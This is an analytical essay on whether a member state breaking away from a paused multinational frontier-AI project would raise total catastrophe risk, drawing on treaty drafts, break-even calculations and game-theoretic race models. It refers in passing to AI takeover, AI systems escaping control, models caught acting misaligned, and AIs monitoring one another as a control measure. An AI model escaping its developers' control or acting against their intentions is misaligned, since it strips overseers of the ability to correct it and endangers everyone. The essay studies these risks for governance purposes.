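# Whether a national AI program that breaks away would be more dangerous than a paused joint project

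## The joint project, the pause and the argument against pausing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Competing private companies build most of them today, and a company that stops to study a danger falls behind those that continue. Some researchers have therefore proposed a joint project, a program to develop frontier AI that several governments fund and oversee together. If it had no serious rival, the project could pause without being overtaken. Its members would stop work on making AI more capable, continue safety research, and resume the capabilities work later.

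One objection is that the pause defeats its own purpose by replacing a careful project with a careless one. The members are sovereign countries, and one that opposes the pause may leave and develop the same technology alone and in a hurry, with fewer safety staff and weaker oversight.

"Dangerous" can mean two things here. One is loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. The other is domination, where one state or group uses AI it controls to impose its will on others. A badly supervised program makes loss of control more likely, but even a well-supervised one could end in domination if it answers to a single government.

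### An Intelsat for AI

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill published an unusually concrete design for a joint project, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought). He describes it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would first build AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It would then build superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability.

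His model is Intelsat, the organization that the United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions required another 12.5%, which it could not get without some European support. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969.

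The AI version would have nine founding members. Five form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill picks for their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries could buy in later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to improve the odds that China joins.

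Votes depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, with the rest going to later members and to countries that keep the rules. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. They include the aims that developers build into the AI, when to deploy a model, and when to release model weights, the numbers that let whoever holds them run and modify a trained model. The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds required. The United States cannot make a major decision alone, but it can block one, because all the other countries together have only 48%.

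Members also promise not to train frontier models outside the project. MacAskill's draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and lets the project adjust it as methods improve. A member may exceed the limit only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the new model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Countries that refuse the rules lose AI-related trade.

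Forethought designed the project to gain this monopoly largely so that it would have more time. MacAskill wants "breathing space" to slow down once AI is rapidly improving AI, and thinks a developer would benefit greatly from being able to stop occasionally, even for just a few months. To widen the lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which he gladly accepts in exchange for the ability to stop and start. His other main aim is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, so the design puts kill switches in the data centers and splits the encrypted weights among the founders.

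The draft treaty has surprisingly little about pausing, given that room to pause is a priority of the design. It does not list a pause among major decisions, and leaves the matter to a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that tie levels of capability to required safeguards. Two-thirds of the votes must approve this policy. If it named a stopping point, a pause would follow from a rule the members had already accepted. If it did not, a pause would presumably count as an ordinary decision, which the United States could order or block alone. The draft also has no clause on withdrawal. MacAskill himself has become more hesitant about the proposal, according to a footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, partly because he now gives more weight to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making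 AI systems behave as their developers intend.

### Why stop near the threshold

The threshold is the capability level at which the members have agreed that further development is dangerous without better safeguards. The argument for going that far before stopping is that safety research gets easier when researchers can study the dangerous system, or something close to it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models how the pace of safety research changes once AGI exists. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can probe it, run it under constraints and use it for safety research. Bostrom assumes that safety progress is very rapid for weeks to months, fast for roughly another year, close to the pace before AGI for several years, and then slow for a long time. Under these assumptions, the best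 pause often lasts months or a few years.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the burst, which he assumes and has not measured. He also counts only the interests of people now alive, some of whom would die during each year of delay when superintelligence might have saved them. Someone who gave weight to future generations would probably wait longer. His pause comes after developers have AGI and before they release it fully, so a joint project with a lower threshold would stop earlier and might get less of the burst.

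MacAskill would also rather have the extra time after AI systems can do research themselves than before, because he expects far more labor to go into safety from that point. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds a political reason, which is that treaties do not last forever. The START treaties on nuclear arms fell apart after thirty years. If an early halt collapsed in the same way, the race would restart, perhaps under worse conditions. Readers who expect a halt to last, or who doubt that studying stronger systems helps, have good grounds to prefer stopping at once.

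*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario behind that summary, gives the fullest account of what would happen during a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its proposal, Plan A, in July. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The two countries remain rivals with separate programs, but the safety work would look much the same in a joint project.

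*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* divides that work into stages. Developers first build strong controls, with independently trained AI systems monitoring one another and adversarial teams testing the defenses. They then use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to produce expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Vast numbers of those systems do alignment research, and the last stage is a new kind of AI whose safety people can understand or even prove. If the research fails, the pause may continue indefinitely.

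Somebody also has to decide when the pause ends. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a procedure for a project that the US government would run alone. Before work resumes, the technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step does not carry intolerable risk, and a board of experts would have to accept it by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them. If the board keeps to the standard anyway, pauses become likely, and nobody can know in advance how long they will last.

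A pause removes only part of the danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of AI agreements, Gan (2026) separates the risk of using a model of a given capability from the risk of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops the risk from training, while the risk from use continues but falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems) also keeps growing during a pause, so anyone who breaks the pause later can move faster than someone who broke it on the first day.

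### The dispute

Suppose the joint project's latest model reaches the threshold and most members want to stop, but one does not. Its government may think the tests are too cautious, fear a country outside the project, or expect to gain more than the others from developing more advanced AI first. The member announces that it will leave if the pause goes ahead. If it leaves, it becomes a departing member, and the frontier AI program it then runs alone is a national program.

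Others have raised versions of this worry, mostly about countries that never signed up. Bostrom writes that a pause can backfire by shifting work towards "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025) describes the objection that countries will not give up a lead only to see less safety-conscious ones overtake them. MIRI answers that a coalition that controls the advanced chips can hold outsiders back. It also concedes that states wanting to leave pose an outsized risk, since the coalition would include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware. A departing member of a joint project would have a further advantage, because its scientists would have helped to build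 the model that caused the alarm.

From here the argument runs to the conclusion that the joint project should not pause at all. It needs four premises.

1. **The pause makes a member leave and race.** Racing is developing as fast as possible in order to get ahead of, or stay ahead of, a rival. A country could leave and then proceed slowly. It could also leave over money or control whatever the others decided about pausing, and then its departure would be no reason against the pause. The section "Whether a member would leave and race" looks at the incentives and the precedents.

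2. **That member can reach the threshold before the pause has done its work.** This depends on what it takes with it and on how long the others need. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of pacing AI development, gives the general condition: a useful pause has to start in time, last long enough to protect development after the restart, and finish within the developer's lead. A pause of a few months, of the kind MacAskill has in mind, might well fit. Plan A's five years would be much harder to fit in. "What a departing member could build, and whether the others could stop it" examines chips, weights and staff.

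3. **Its program would be less safe than the joint one.** The comparison has to be with the joint project as it would be if it did not pause, pressing on past the threshold with its safety problems unsolved. Setting a racing country beside a cautious project that has stopped makes the premise look easier than it is. If the national program were exactly as safe as an unpaused joint project, the pause would achieve little, but it would do little harm. Only a safety gap makes it harmful. "Whether the national program would be less safe" takes up staff, oversight and the pressure to hurry.

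4. **The others have no better response than to keep developing.** They might offer the unhappy member a shorter pause, or a larger share of the benefits. They might also turn to denial measures, steps that keep chips, weights or staff from a national program or disable what it has. The same section that asks what a departing member could build also asks whether such measures would work.

All four are matters of degree. For example, a threat to leave may be slightly serious or almost entirely serious, and the safety gap may be wide or narrow. Whether the pause raises the overall danger depends on how the four combine, which "When pausing would raise the total risk" calculates.

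### What can count as evidence

No joint project of this kind exists as of December 2026, so no country has left one. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle-sized powers build frontier AI together without the United States or China, and they acknowledge that their plan has no direct precedent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) draft a treaty for a halt and write that the political will for one does not yet exist. The evidence on the four premises is therefore indirect.

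In the main example of Gan's formal model, a country is six months behind the leader and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If both halt and the follower breaks the agreement two years later, it catches up in under six months because compute has grown in the meantime. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Unlike Gan's follower, a country leaving the joint project would start level with it, so the other members would have less time to respond.

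Treaty drafts are useful mainly because they show what their writers thought they had to guard against. MIRI's agreement requires a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its own chip clusters, while MacAskill's draft has no comparable requirement. Neither draft shows whether a government that had decided to race would comply.

How companies and governments act under competition is also relevant. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. This is a real example of how a company responded to competitive pressure, though a government, unlike a company, can requisition data centers or close a border.

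According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, European governments considered threatening to set up a rival satellite system when the talks began, but they realized that their technology was not good enough and negotiated for the best terms they could get. This suggests that the strength of a threat to leave depends largely on how well the country could manage alone. The comparison with an AI pause is limited, though, because the Europeans in 1964 were bargaining over shares in a business and faced no demand to stop building satellites for fear that the next one might be catastrophic.

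## When pausing would raise the total risk

The relevant comparison is between the total risk if the joint project pauses and the total risk if it continues. Both totals include the risk of catastrophe from every program, whoever runs it.

Gan's model of a leader and a follower shows that measuring only the leader's risk can be badly misleading. The follower races whatever the leader does. In one version, the leader has a risk ceiling and slows down whenever the danger in a given month gets too high. This lowers the chance that the leader's program ends in catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the chance of a catastrophe from either program rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late, when its models are already very capable, and the follower catches up. In the same model, a complete 12-month halt spent on safety research lowers the total risk from 80% to 29%. These numbers describe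 only a scenario, but they show that restraint by one developer can either raise or lower the total risk.

### The break-even chance of departure

Four quantities are enough for a first calculation. Until domination comes in below, "catastrophe" means loss of control.

- **c** is the risk of catastrophe if the project continues.
- **r** is the risk left if the project pauses and later resumes.
- **k** is the risk of catastrophe if a national program reaches the threshold.
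- **x** is the chance that, after a pause, a member leaves and gets there before the pause has done its work.

Later sections look at the evidence on x and k. Suppose for now that nobody would leave a project that continues, so that continuing carries a risk of c. A pause leads to a dangerous national program with probability x and to a completed pause the rest of the time, which makes its total risk

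xk + (1 − x)r.

This is a weighted average of k and r. If the pause lowers the project's own risk, r is below c, and the average can exceed c only if k is above c. In other words, the national program has to be more dangerous than the joint project would be if it pressed on. Even that is not enough, because a very dangerous program that will almost certainly never exist adds little to the average. Setting the two totals equal and solving for x gives the break-even:

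x = (c − r) / (k − r).

The top line is the risk that the pause removes when everybody stays. The bottom line is how much worse things get when a national program takes the place of a completed pause. The pause defeats itself only when x is higher than this ratio. (If r is not below c, the pause is a bad idea even with every member loyal, and nobody needs an argument about departures to reject it.)

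If c is 0.20, k is 0.40 and a very effective pause leaves r at 0.05, the break-even value of x is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. All the values here are illustrative. If x is 0.15, pausing gives a total risk of about 0.10, half the risk of continuing, so the project should pause even though the national program would be twice as dangerous as the continuing project. If x is 0.56, pausing gives a total risk of about 0.25, so the project should not pause.

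If the pause achieves little and leaves r at 0.18, the break-even probability falls to 0.09, so a one-in-ten chance of a successful departure is enough for the pause to raise the total risk. Members who agree to a token pause as a compromise therefore take on the full risk of a breakup for a reduction in risk of two percentage points.

The table gives the break-even for other values, with c still at 0.20.

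| | k = 0.25 | k = 0.40 | k = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| r = 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| r = 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| r = 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Some estimates put these risks much further apart. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with ten years of strong international cooperation and at 75% where developers make almost no effort to prevent it. Using those figures for r and k, and keeping c at 0.20, the break-even is 0.19. So even an excellent pause can raise the total risk if a reckless program might replace it.

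Whether a pause raises the total risk also depends on c. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* works through an example in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover and a slower, regulated pace carries about 40%. With those numbers for c and r, even a national program that was certain to end in catastrophe would make the pause raise the total risk only if x were above 0.58. Someone who thinks the joint project is likely to end in catastrophe therefore has little reason to worry that a departing member would do worse. But if c is only 0.05 and k is 0.40, even a pause that removed all of the project's own risk would raise the total risk once x passed 0.125. The objection therefore comes most naturally from people who think the joint project could continue fairly safely, and they have less reason to want a pause in the first place.

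The comparison so far assumes that nobody leaves a project that continues, which favors the objection. Suppose instead that the chance that a member would leave anyway and reach the threshold is 0.30. Continuing then carries a risk of 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.26. The pause at x = 0.56, which was riskier than continuing under the earlier assumption, is now slightly less risky at 0.25, and the break-even value of x rises from 0.43 to 0.60.

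Only the extra departures count against the pause. If a member that would have left anyway also leaves a paused project, 30 of the 56 points would have occurred without the pause. The other 26 come from the 70 cases in which everyone would otherwise have stayed, a rate of 0.37, which is below the original break-even of 0.43. A government's warning that "they will leave if we pause" is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how likely they are to leave if the project does not pause.

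### Adding domination

A national program that keeps control of its AI avoids the catastrophe counted so far, but it could still end in domination. Suppose that outcome is 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe. The expected harm from the national program is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the first break-even drops from 0.43 to 0.28.

When domination is counted as a danger, a pause can also backfire even if the national program is no less safe than the continuing joint project. Suppose the two are equally safe, with k and c both at 0.20. The pause cannot backfire if loss of control is the only danger, but with domination included at the same weight of 0.3, it backfires once x passes 0.38.

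People often switch between two dangers, AI takeover and one country's dominance, without saying so. The AI Futures Project says that its post is about minimizing existential risk, and its percentages are for AI takeover, but the objection it answers is that slowing down at home would "let China win". Part of its reply is that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It is reasonable to worry about both dangers, but they require different arguments. If someone argues that a national program would be careless and is told that it would have a competent safety team, they might answer that one country would then own superintelligence. That may well be true, but it is a new argument, which needs evidence about which government would leave and what would restrain it. A better safety team increases this second danger because it makes the program more likely to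 succeed.

Nobody can consistently argue that loss of control and domination are both very likely, because domination requires a program that stays under control. If k is 0.90, the chance of a controlled success is only 0.10, and at a weight of 0.3 domination adds just 0.03 to the total risk.

How heavily to weigh domination depends on the values of whoever is judging. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states may race even when catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gains supremacy, and because they see defeat and lost sovereignty as the worse outcome. If domination is treated as exactly as bad as catastrophe, the break-even falls to 0.16. A government that fears domination that much could refuse almost any pause, so it is worth asking governments to state the weight they use.

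Domination counts against the pause only to the extent that a national program's success would be worse than the joint project's. In MacAskill's design, the United States holds a majority of the votes, and a country outside the project might see little difference between that and American control. If success by either program were 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe, the extra harm would cancel out and the break-even would return to 0.43.

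### How much danger a pause removes

The members can influence r more than most of the other numbers, in large part through how they use the pause. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month halt leaves a total risk of 29% if the leader moves its compute from capabilities research into safety research. If the leader instead uses all its compute to serve customers, the total is 71%, and the follower overtakes it. The speed of AI progress after the restart also matters. When the dangerous stretch of development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best pause of about a year cuts the total only from 87% to 49%, because a year of extra safety work is small compared with the development still to come.

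*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates the value of pausing for one more month as the protection that a month of safety research adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger of keeping the present models for another month. If the research produces nothing, the pause raises the total risk. If it produces a lot, an early month of pausing removes far more danger than it adds. In the paper's main scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. Moving the compute from capabilities work into safety makes learning 2.16 times as fast. Moving all compute into safety, including the customers' share, multiplies the safety budget by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because returns diminish quickly and half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute.

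The timing result is less favorable to a project that plans to stop near the threshold. The scenario runs for 18 months, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The value of a pause declines throughout and turns negative around month 16, because by then the existing model is dangerous and little development remains for a pause to make safer. Bostrom argued for waiting because stronger systems make safety research more productive. The paper tests a version of this in which productivity triples over the 18 months, and the best time to start a year-long pause is still the beginning. The best start moves to about month nine only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, and the later start then gives a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. A pause would still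 be worthwhile at a threshold some way before the final months, but might not be at one set just before AI surpasses top experts.

Some of r comes from models that already exist. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms whose shared risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm's technology exceeds what safety work can handle. After a halt, this risk lasts until safety catches up. If the leading firm is six months of full-speed development beyond that limit, and safety advances at half that speed, the risk takes a year to disappear. A joint project could shorten its exposure by withdrawing its newest model from use. The AI Futures Project recommends this when developers catch a model doing something clearly misaligned, since slowing down would leave that model running.

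*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence also leaves more time for other catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might have prevented. This added risk hardly matters for a pause of a few months, but it could matter over decades.

### Ending the pause

A pause that ends too early leaves r close to c. A longer pause lowers r, but it can also raise x because it gives an unhappy member more time to leave and catch up. Continuing with the illustrative numbers, suppose a short pause gives r = 0.10 and x = 0.10, while a long one gives r = 0.05 and x = 0.40. The total risk is then 0.13 with the short pause and 0.19 with the long one, so the long pause is the worse choice even though it makes the project itself safer.

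Existing treaties offer little guidance on when to stop. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly provide for countries that want to leave before then.

Finke judges conditions for ending a pause by whether they track the level of danger, whether the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave each country, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it has almost nothing to do with safety. Developers who expect the pause to end on that date may also spend the time preparing to move faster afterwards. An absence of AI accidents is also easy to check, but it is weak evidence, because stronger models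 may not be safe even if models under restrictions are. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an accident deliberately.

Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but the parties may not agree on what counts as progress. Scher and colleagues would look for an established consensus among experts that alignment methods work. Finke thinks governments might not accept the experts' verdict, because they care about different risks or are more or less cautious. A narrower test would be easier to settle. For example, the members might require a model of a given capability that produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it. In one attempt at this that Finke describes, nobody got harmful output on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of testing, but several people did within five days when the developers opened a public challenge. A joint project that had resumed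 after the first result would have been falsely reassured.

Since nobody can yet write a good condition, Finke recommends starting the restrictions and setting up an organization to work out the condition while they are in force. The agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension if the countries could not agree. Any country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center, so members would have time to respond if an outsider acquired the chips to catch up.

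Finke proposes a cap on training compute among the NATO countries and China, under which AI would still improve slowly. In a joint project, a five-year halt would give a departing member a great deal of time, so the members would do better to agree on the condition before they reach the threshold. Agreeing would at least be easier within a joint project. Scher and colleagues make a cautious, globally monitored project one of the conditions for lifting their own halt. Such a project would still need rules for starting and ending restrictions, but Finke thinks it could set them under much better circumstances than competing countries could.

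### Resuming when a member breaks away

The members can also decide in advance to restart early if someone leaves. This gives up part of the benefit of pausing, but it can prevent the worst outcome. In the earlier case where x was 0.56, pausing was a mistake. Suppose that in half of those departures the others restart and stay ahead, with a risk of 0.20, the same as if they had never paused. Then x falls to 0.28, and the average r rises to about 0.11 because some pauses now end early. The total risk drops from about 0.25 to 0.19, so pausing is again slightly better than continuing.

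This assumes that staying ahead is enough. Gan's figure of 29% for the year-long pause depends on the same assumption, that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other program, perhaps by using its AI for defense. If the follower continues its program, the pause lowers the total risk only from 99% to 94%. If the follower continues but adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the total after a pause is 47%. The remaining members may therefore gain more by giving their safety results to the country that left than by staying ahead of it.

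They also have to be willing to restart. In Gan's analysis, a government should restart if the position it would recover is worth the extra cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. This is the case when the risks are fairly mild. But when a two-sided race carries an 80% risk, the leader would rather keep waiting, and its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A member that wanted to leave would therefore do best to leave early, while the others were still too frightened to restart.

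The compute that builds up during a pause would speed up a restart as well as a breakaway. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on the threat that both sides would lose their data centers to deter a breach. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that, after a breach, the side that had kept the agreement would have to choose between a certain and enormous economic loss and racing a rival that was already ahead. If it chose to race, it would develop its most dangerous models in more of a hurry and with more compute than it had when it paused.

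## Whether a member would leave and race

The break-even calculation took x as given. x is the chance that a member leaves and reaches the threshold in time, and it depends on whether the member is able to do so, which the next section covers, and whether it would want to race. If its AI escaped control, its own people would suffer the catastrophe along with everyone else. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the key question about any AI agreement is whether, for a given country, the extra chance of winning outweighs the extra risk of catastrophe.

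### Two developers and a shared danger

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety advances at a fixed rate between zero and one, whatever the firms do. The shared risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety work can handle, not on the size of its lead over the other firm. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does, and its own progress has the larger effect.

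The firms could advance no faster than safety does, which would avoid all risk but slow their growth. Whether they do so depends on how high the risk would be in a race.

- **Low risk: only racing.** Each firm can guarantee itself more by racing than it would get from lasting joint restraint, so restraint falls apart.
- **Intermediate risk: racing or restraint.** Each firm holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
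- **High risk: only restraint.** A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did, so a permanent race is not stable.

The cutoffs between these cases come from how slowing down changes a firm's profits. Let g be the speed of safety, a the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety gives up 1 − g of progress, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)a. If its rival slows down too, the firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)b. When the risk above the safety level is constant, racing is the only stable outcome if that risk is below (1 − g)(a − b), and restraint is the only one if it is above (1 − g)a.

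In one of their examples, g is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is equivalent to a constant 0.9. Both firms would do better if both held back. But if the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing would earn it about 1.5% less than racing from the start, a small loss but enough to rule out the slowdown.

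Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race between countries to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, much like the intermediate case. Each side prefers joint restraint and races only because it doubts the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The difference matters for a joint project because inspections and reassurance can resolve distrust but do little to stop a member that would race anyway.

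In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety progress is faster, or the players are more patient. This counts against the objection that a member would leave a paused project and race. A joint project would pause because its tests had found serious danger, which is when its members have the most to lose from a race. But the members have to believe the tests, and a member that wants to leave may well doubt them.

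### The follower keeps racing

Restraint in this model is uneven, because a firm that is behind races until it catches up while the leader waits for it. The leader may first push a little further ahead, then stops until either safety or its rival has caught up. Once the two firms are level, if they are ahead of safety, they both wait for it to catch up, and then advance only as fast as it does. The leader accepts this because a follower adds nothing to the risk while it is behind. The follower also has a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

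A country that left and raced might therefore not ruin the pause, provided it stopped once it caught up with the others. Fudenberg and Koh can treat the follower as harmless because one safety level applies to both firms. But a national program with worse safety could cause a disaster while it was still behind. It would also start roughly level with the joint project, so the waiting period might be very short.

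Two equally advanced firms stop only if their models are not too far beyond what safety can handle. If the gap is larger, both prefer to race, because safety would take a long time to catch up and their existing models would be dangerous throughout the wait. A joint project that delayed its pause too long could therefore give its members a good reason to leave.

Fudenberg and Koh modeled profit-maximizing firms, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model consider only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to society would hold back more readily, and a government presumably cares whether its citizens survive. But a government may also fear domination, whereas the worst a rival in the model can do, short of disaster, is reduce the other firm's profits.

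### What secrecy does to restraint

The model so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models internal for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm could then race for that whole time before its rival noticed, and keep the lead it gained. At intermediate risk, the firms hold back only if the delay is short enough. With constant risk and the numbers from the example above, lowering the risk from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest tolerable delay by more than four-fifths. If the danger looks only moderate, the members need to see one another's progress almost immediately to deter racing.

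As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on unreleased models. A joint project would have something like this from the start, since its members would work on the same models. It would lose that advantage if a member secretly prepared its own program at home.

Gan calculates how much monitoring it takes to deter a secret breakout from a 36-month pause. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time and 1.0 if it is caught. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating no better than complying on average. That removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

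Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from cooperating. As compute grows, a country that cheats catches up faster, so monitoring has to become more intensive. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries commit to the same level of safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts 25.5 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control.

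The result for countries of equal capability is the most relevant to a joint project, because its members would have the same models at the time of the dispute. Between such countries, an agreement holds only if a country that broke out would need a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, the others could not respond in time.

### Where the race models began

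Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a precaution level from 0 to 1, and more precaution slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precaution level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

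If every team knows how skilled the others are, the best team can take precautions equal to its lead over the second-best team, divided by the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its precautions are 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore favor building trust and merging teams into joint projects. A departure would do the opposite by adding a team, shrinking the lead and probably leaving some bitterness.

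In Armstrong's model, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another. This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result because the two models cover different situations. Armstrong's teams have no agreement to protect, so learning that a rival is close behind only tempts them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep each other from racing by threatening to race in response, but a firm can't carry out that threat until it learns that the other has started. Openness is therefore valuable while the joint project holds together. After a breakup, news that the national program was close behind might make the remaining members less careful.

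### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapt this model to two states competing for superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. Four variables determine the outcome:

- **The capability gap** is how far the leading state is ahead of the other, the laggard.
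- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control (C)** is how bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C.
- **Technological uncertainty** is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more there is, the less a state gains by cutting corners.

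A state that pauses is perfectly safe, and it may still win later. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these surveys, which covered more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. That supports a figure of roughly this size, but it gives little evidence of how much of the danger comes from racing.

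They name four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states fear a catastrophe enough to pause. In "Preemption", both race, which happens most often when they are nearly level. In "Trust", both would rather pause together than race together, but each worries that the other will race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard takes the chance to race, which is the case that matches a member leaving the joint project.

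Their formulas show how subversion comes about. Suppose the winner takes everything and uncertainty is as low as in their first illustration, so racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. A laggard that has a 10% chance of winning if both states pause can raise it to 33% by racing alone, but it then accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe (15% of 33%). Racing is worth it unless C is above 3.7. The leader's chance of winning drops from 90% to 67%, but joining the race would expose it to a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it keeps pausing if C is above about 1.0. When C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

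Unlike this laggard, a departing member would start about level, with a 50% chance of winning if everyone paused and an 82% chance if it alone raced. Because it has a good chance of winning safely, it has more to lose by racing, so it would pause if C were above 1.6. It might also get a share of the benefits if it stayed, which would make W smaller. The table gives the value of C above which the country would rather pause than race, if the others are pausing.

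| Winner's advantage | 50% chance of winning if all pause | 10% chance of winning if all pause |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| W = 0.3 | pauses at any cost | 0.4 |

With W at 0.3, a member that is level with the others has no reason to race even if a catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. Generous sharing can therefore do as much as fear to keep the project together, if members trust the promise to share. But a promise to share wealth and power after superintelligence may be hard to believe, especially if one country holds most of the votes.

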